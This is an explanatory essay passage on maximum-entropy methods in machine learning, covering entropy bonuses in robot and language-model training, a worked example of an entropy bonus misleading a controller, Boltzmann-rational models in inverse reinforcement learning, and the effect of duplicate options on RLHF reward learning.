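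Ordinary training usually shows a model only one way of splitting each text into tokens. *TOAST* (2026) measures the effect in models that control robots, where different token sequences can stand for the same movement. It compares the standard sequence for each movement with 63 alternatives. Models trained only on the standard sequences strongly favoured them, while training on randomly chosen alternatives reduced this preference to nearly zero. An entropy bonus spreads probability towards alternatives whether or not they differ in meaning.

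Most tokens in a vocabulary make no sense at a given point in a text, and this has caused more trouble than duplicates. If a bonus raises the chance of a senseless token to one in 200 at each position, a 512-token answer has a 92 percent chance of containing at least one. *TRE* (2026) attributes the poor results of entropy bonuses in language models to this accumulation of risk. In one of its tests, with answers of up to 512 tokens, a strong bonus reduced performance by 64.1 percent. *Rethinking Entropy Regularization in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that strong bonuses turned coherent solutions into largely meaningless text. Before training, only a few tokens had high entropy, often words such as "Once" and "Then" that steer an argument, so the paper suggests applying the bonus selectively.

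The entropy formula doesn't contain the knowledge about text that is used to choose those positions. It is also unclear whether language models need an entropy bonus. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a review, cites strong results with and without one.

### When entropy misleads a controller

*When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) shows that an entropy bonus can lead an agent to the wrong choice even after perfect training. In the paper's toy example, an agent first chooses between a good state and a bad one. In the good state, it picks a number between −1 and 1 and gets a reward of 1 if the number is within 0.1 of zero, or −20 otherwise. In the bad state, every number gives a reward of −1. The agent should go to the good state and pick zero.

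With a bonus of weight 1, the value of a state is the logarithm of the integral of exp(reward) over the available actions. If we ignore the example's slight discounting of later rewards, the values are

good state: 1 + log 0.2 ≈ −0.61,

bad state: −1 + log 2 ≈ −0.31.

The bad state scores higher because the agent can act completely at random there without making things worse. The optimal policy under the bonus goes there with probability 0.575.

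The result also depends on the scale of the controls. Suppose an engineer relabels the dial in the good state so that the same safe settings cover half of its range instead of a tenth. The good state is then worth about 1, and the agent chooses it with probability .79, even though the machine itself hasn't changed. This is the same problem as with the cube's side and volume, except that here the choice of scale affects what a machine does.

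Zhang and colleagues proved that adding suitable intermediate states to any problem with continuous actions can make the entropy-maximizing policy follow any distribution at a chosen state, including the worst one, without changing which actions are truly best. In their simulations, soft actor-critic (SAC), the leading method with an entropy bonus, did worse than proximal policy optimization (PPO) at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor and controlling a four-legged robot. At critical moments, such as when the vehicle was about to leave its path, the bonus made further drifting look attractive because many actions were possible afterwards.

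SAC did better than PPO in three other tasks, including one in which the agent had to get around a wall and PPO got stuck. The entropy bonus helped there by making the agent try moves that looked poor at the time. When Zhang and colleagues switched the bonus off wherever it greatly distorted the values, SAC mostly corrected its mistakes with the vehicle and the quadrotor. They don't offer this as a practical algorithm, because checking for the distortion is unrealistic in large problems. The simulations are better evidence than the theorem that the problem matters, because the theorem describes artificial states. They also show that the problem isn't a reason to abandon entropy bonuses everywhere.

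### Inferring goals from behaviour

Some methods also use MaxEnt to infer what people want from their behavior. Suppose a robot sees someone walk to a door several times and records features of each path, such as its length and its distance from a table. Many distributions over paths match the observed averages of these features. MaxEnt inverse reinforcement learning, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, picks the one with the highest entropy. In that distribution, each path's probability is proportional to exp(reward), where the reward is a weighted sum of the features and the weights show what the person cares about. As with the gambler's die, the method treats an observed average as an expected value.

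Researchers call this model of choice Boltzmann rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists the MaxEnt derivation among the model's justifications but argues that the model is too simple, because random noise is not the only reason people depart from the best choice. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the exact value of every option.

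The model also depends on how the robot lists the options. If two routes are equally good, each has probability 1/2. If the robot adds a near copy of the right-hand route to its list, the probability of the left-hand route falls to 1/3, although the walker still faces the same basic choice. Economists have known about this problem since Gérard Debreu described it in 1960.

Listing duplicate routes affects what the robot learns as well as what it predicts. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that a person is indifferent between left and right, or that she favours right enough to be three times as likely to choose it when there is one route on each side. If she goes right in that case, the probability that she favours right rises from .5 to .6. If the right-hand route is listed three times, it rises only to .545, because the robot then expects her to go right most of the time even if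 she is indifferent.

Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested this in *LESS is More* with an online study in which participants chose a path around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5 percent chose the left. Another group had three similar routes on the right. The Boltzmann model predicted that only 23 percent of this group would go left, but 41 percent did.

Bobu and colleagues' fix, LESS, divides exp(reward) by a measure of how many similar paths there are, so exact copies share the probability of one option. LESS predicted 47.5 percent for the second group, and the difference from the observed 41 percent was not statistically significant. The study is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but weaker evidence for LESS, because the second group had only 37 people.

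Twelve people also guided a robot arm carrying a mug, to test whether the robot's conclusions changed when it compared each demonstration with a different random sample of paths. When the task was to keep the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent conclusions than the Boltzmann model with samples of up to 100 paths, and the difference disappeared with larger samples. When the robot learned from all 12 demonstrations together, however, the Boltzmann model was more consistent at the smallest sample size.

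LESS still needs someone to decide which features make two paths similar. This resembles Halpern and Koller's compromise, in which the user states which differences between descriptions are unimportant. It is reasonable to ask a robot's designers to choose the features, since they usually know more about paths than about the right prior over them.

The Boltzmann assumption remains standard in RLHF, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which proposes varying the assumed amount of noise from one comparison to another. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) argues that comparing answers in pairs doesn't avoid the problem of duplicates, even though each comparison has only two options. If people choose between "dog" and "cat", adding "feline" should take votes from "cat" and leave "dog" alone, but the standard models assume that it takes votes from both in proportion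 to their shares.

Copies of an answer can even reverse a ranking when people disagree. Suppose answer B beats answers R and G in 60 percent of comparisons each, while R beats G in 75 percent. If every pair appears equally often, the standard model ranks answers by their average win rate, so B leads R by .600 to .575. Adding a copy of G to the data raises R's average to .633 and leaves B's at .600, so R takes the lead. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) therefore proposes, as a requirement for RLHF, that adding a copy of an existing answer should not change the learned rewards.

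*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) produced a related reversal by training on synthetic preferences. With two options, the RLHF policy almost always chose the one the majority favoured, but when the data included a third option, it almost always chose the other of the original two. Maximal lotteries, a voting method, kept nearly all the probability on the majority's choice in both cases. A KL penalty wouldn't stop the policy from depending on which options are in the data, because that dependence comes from the reward.
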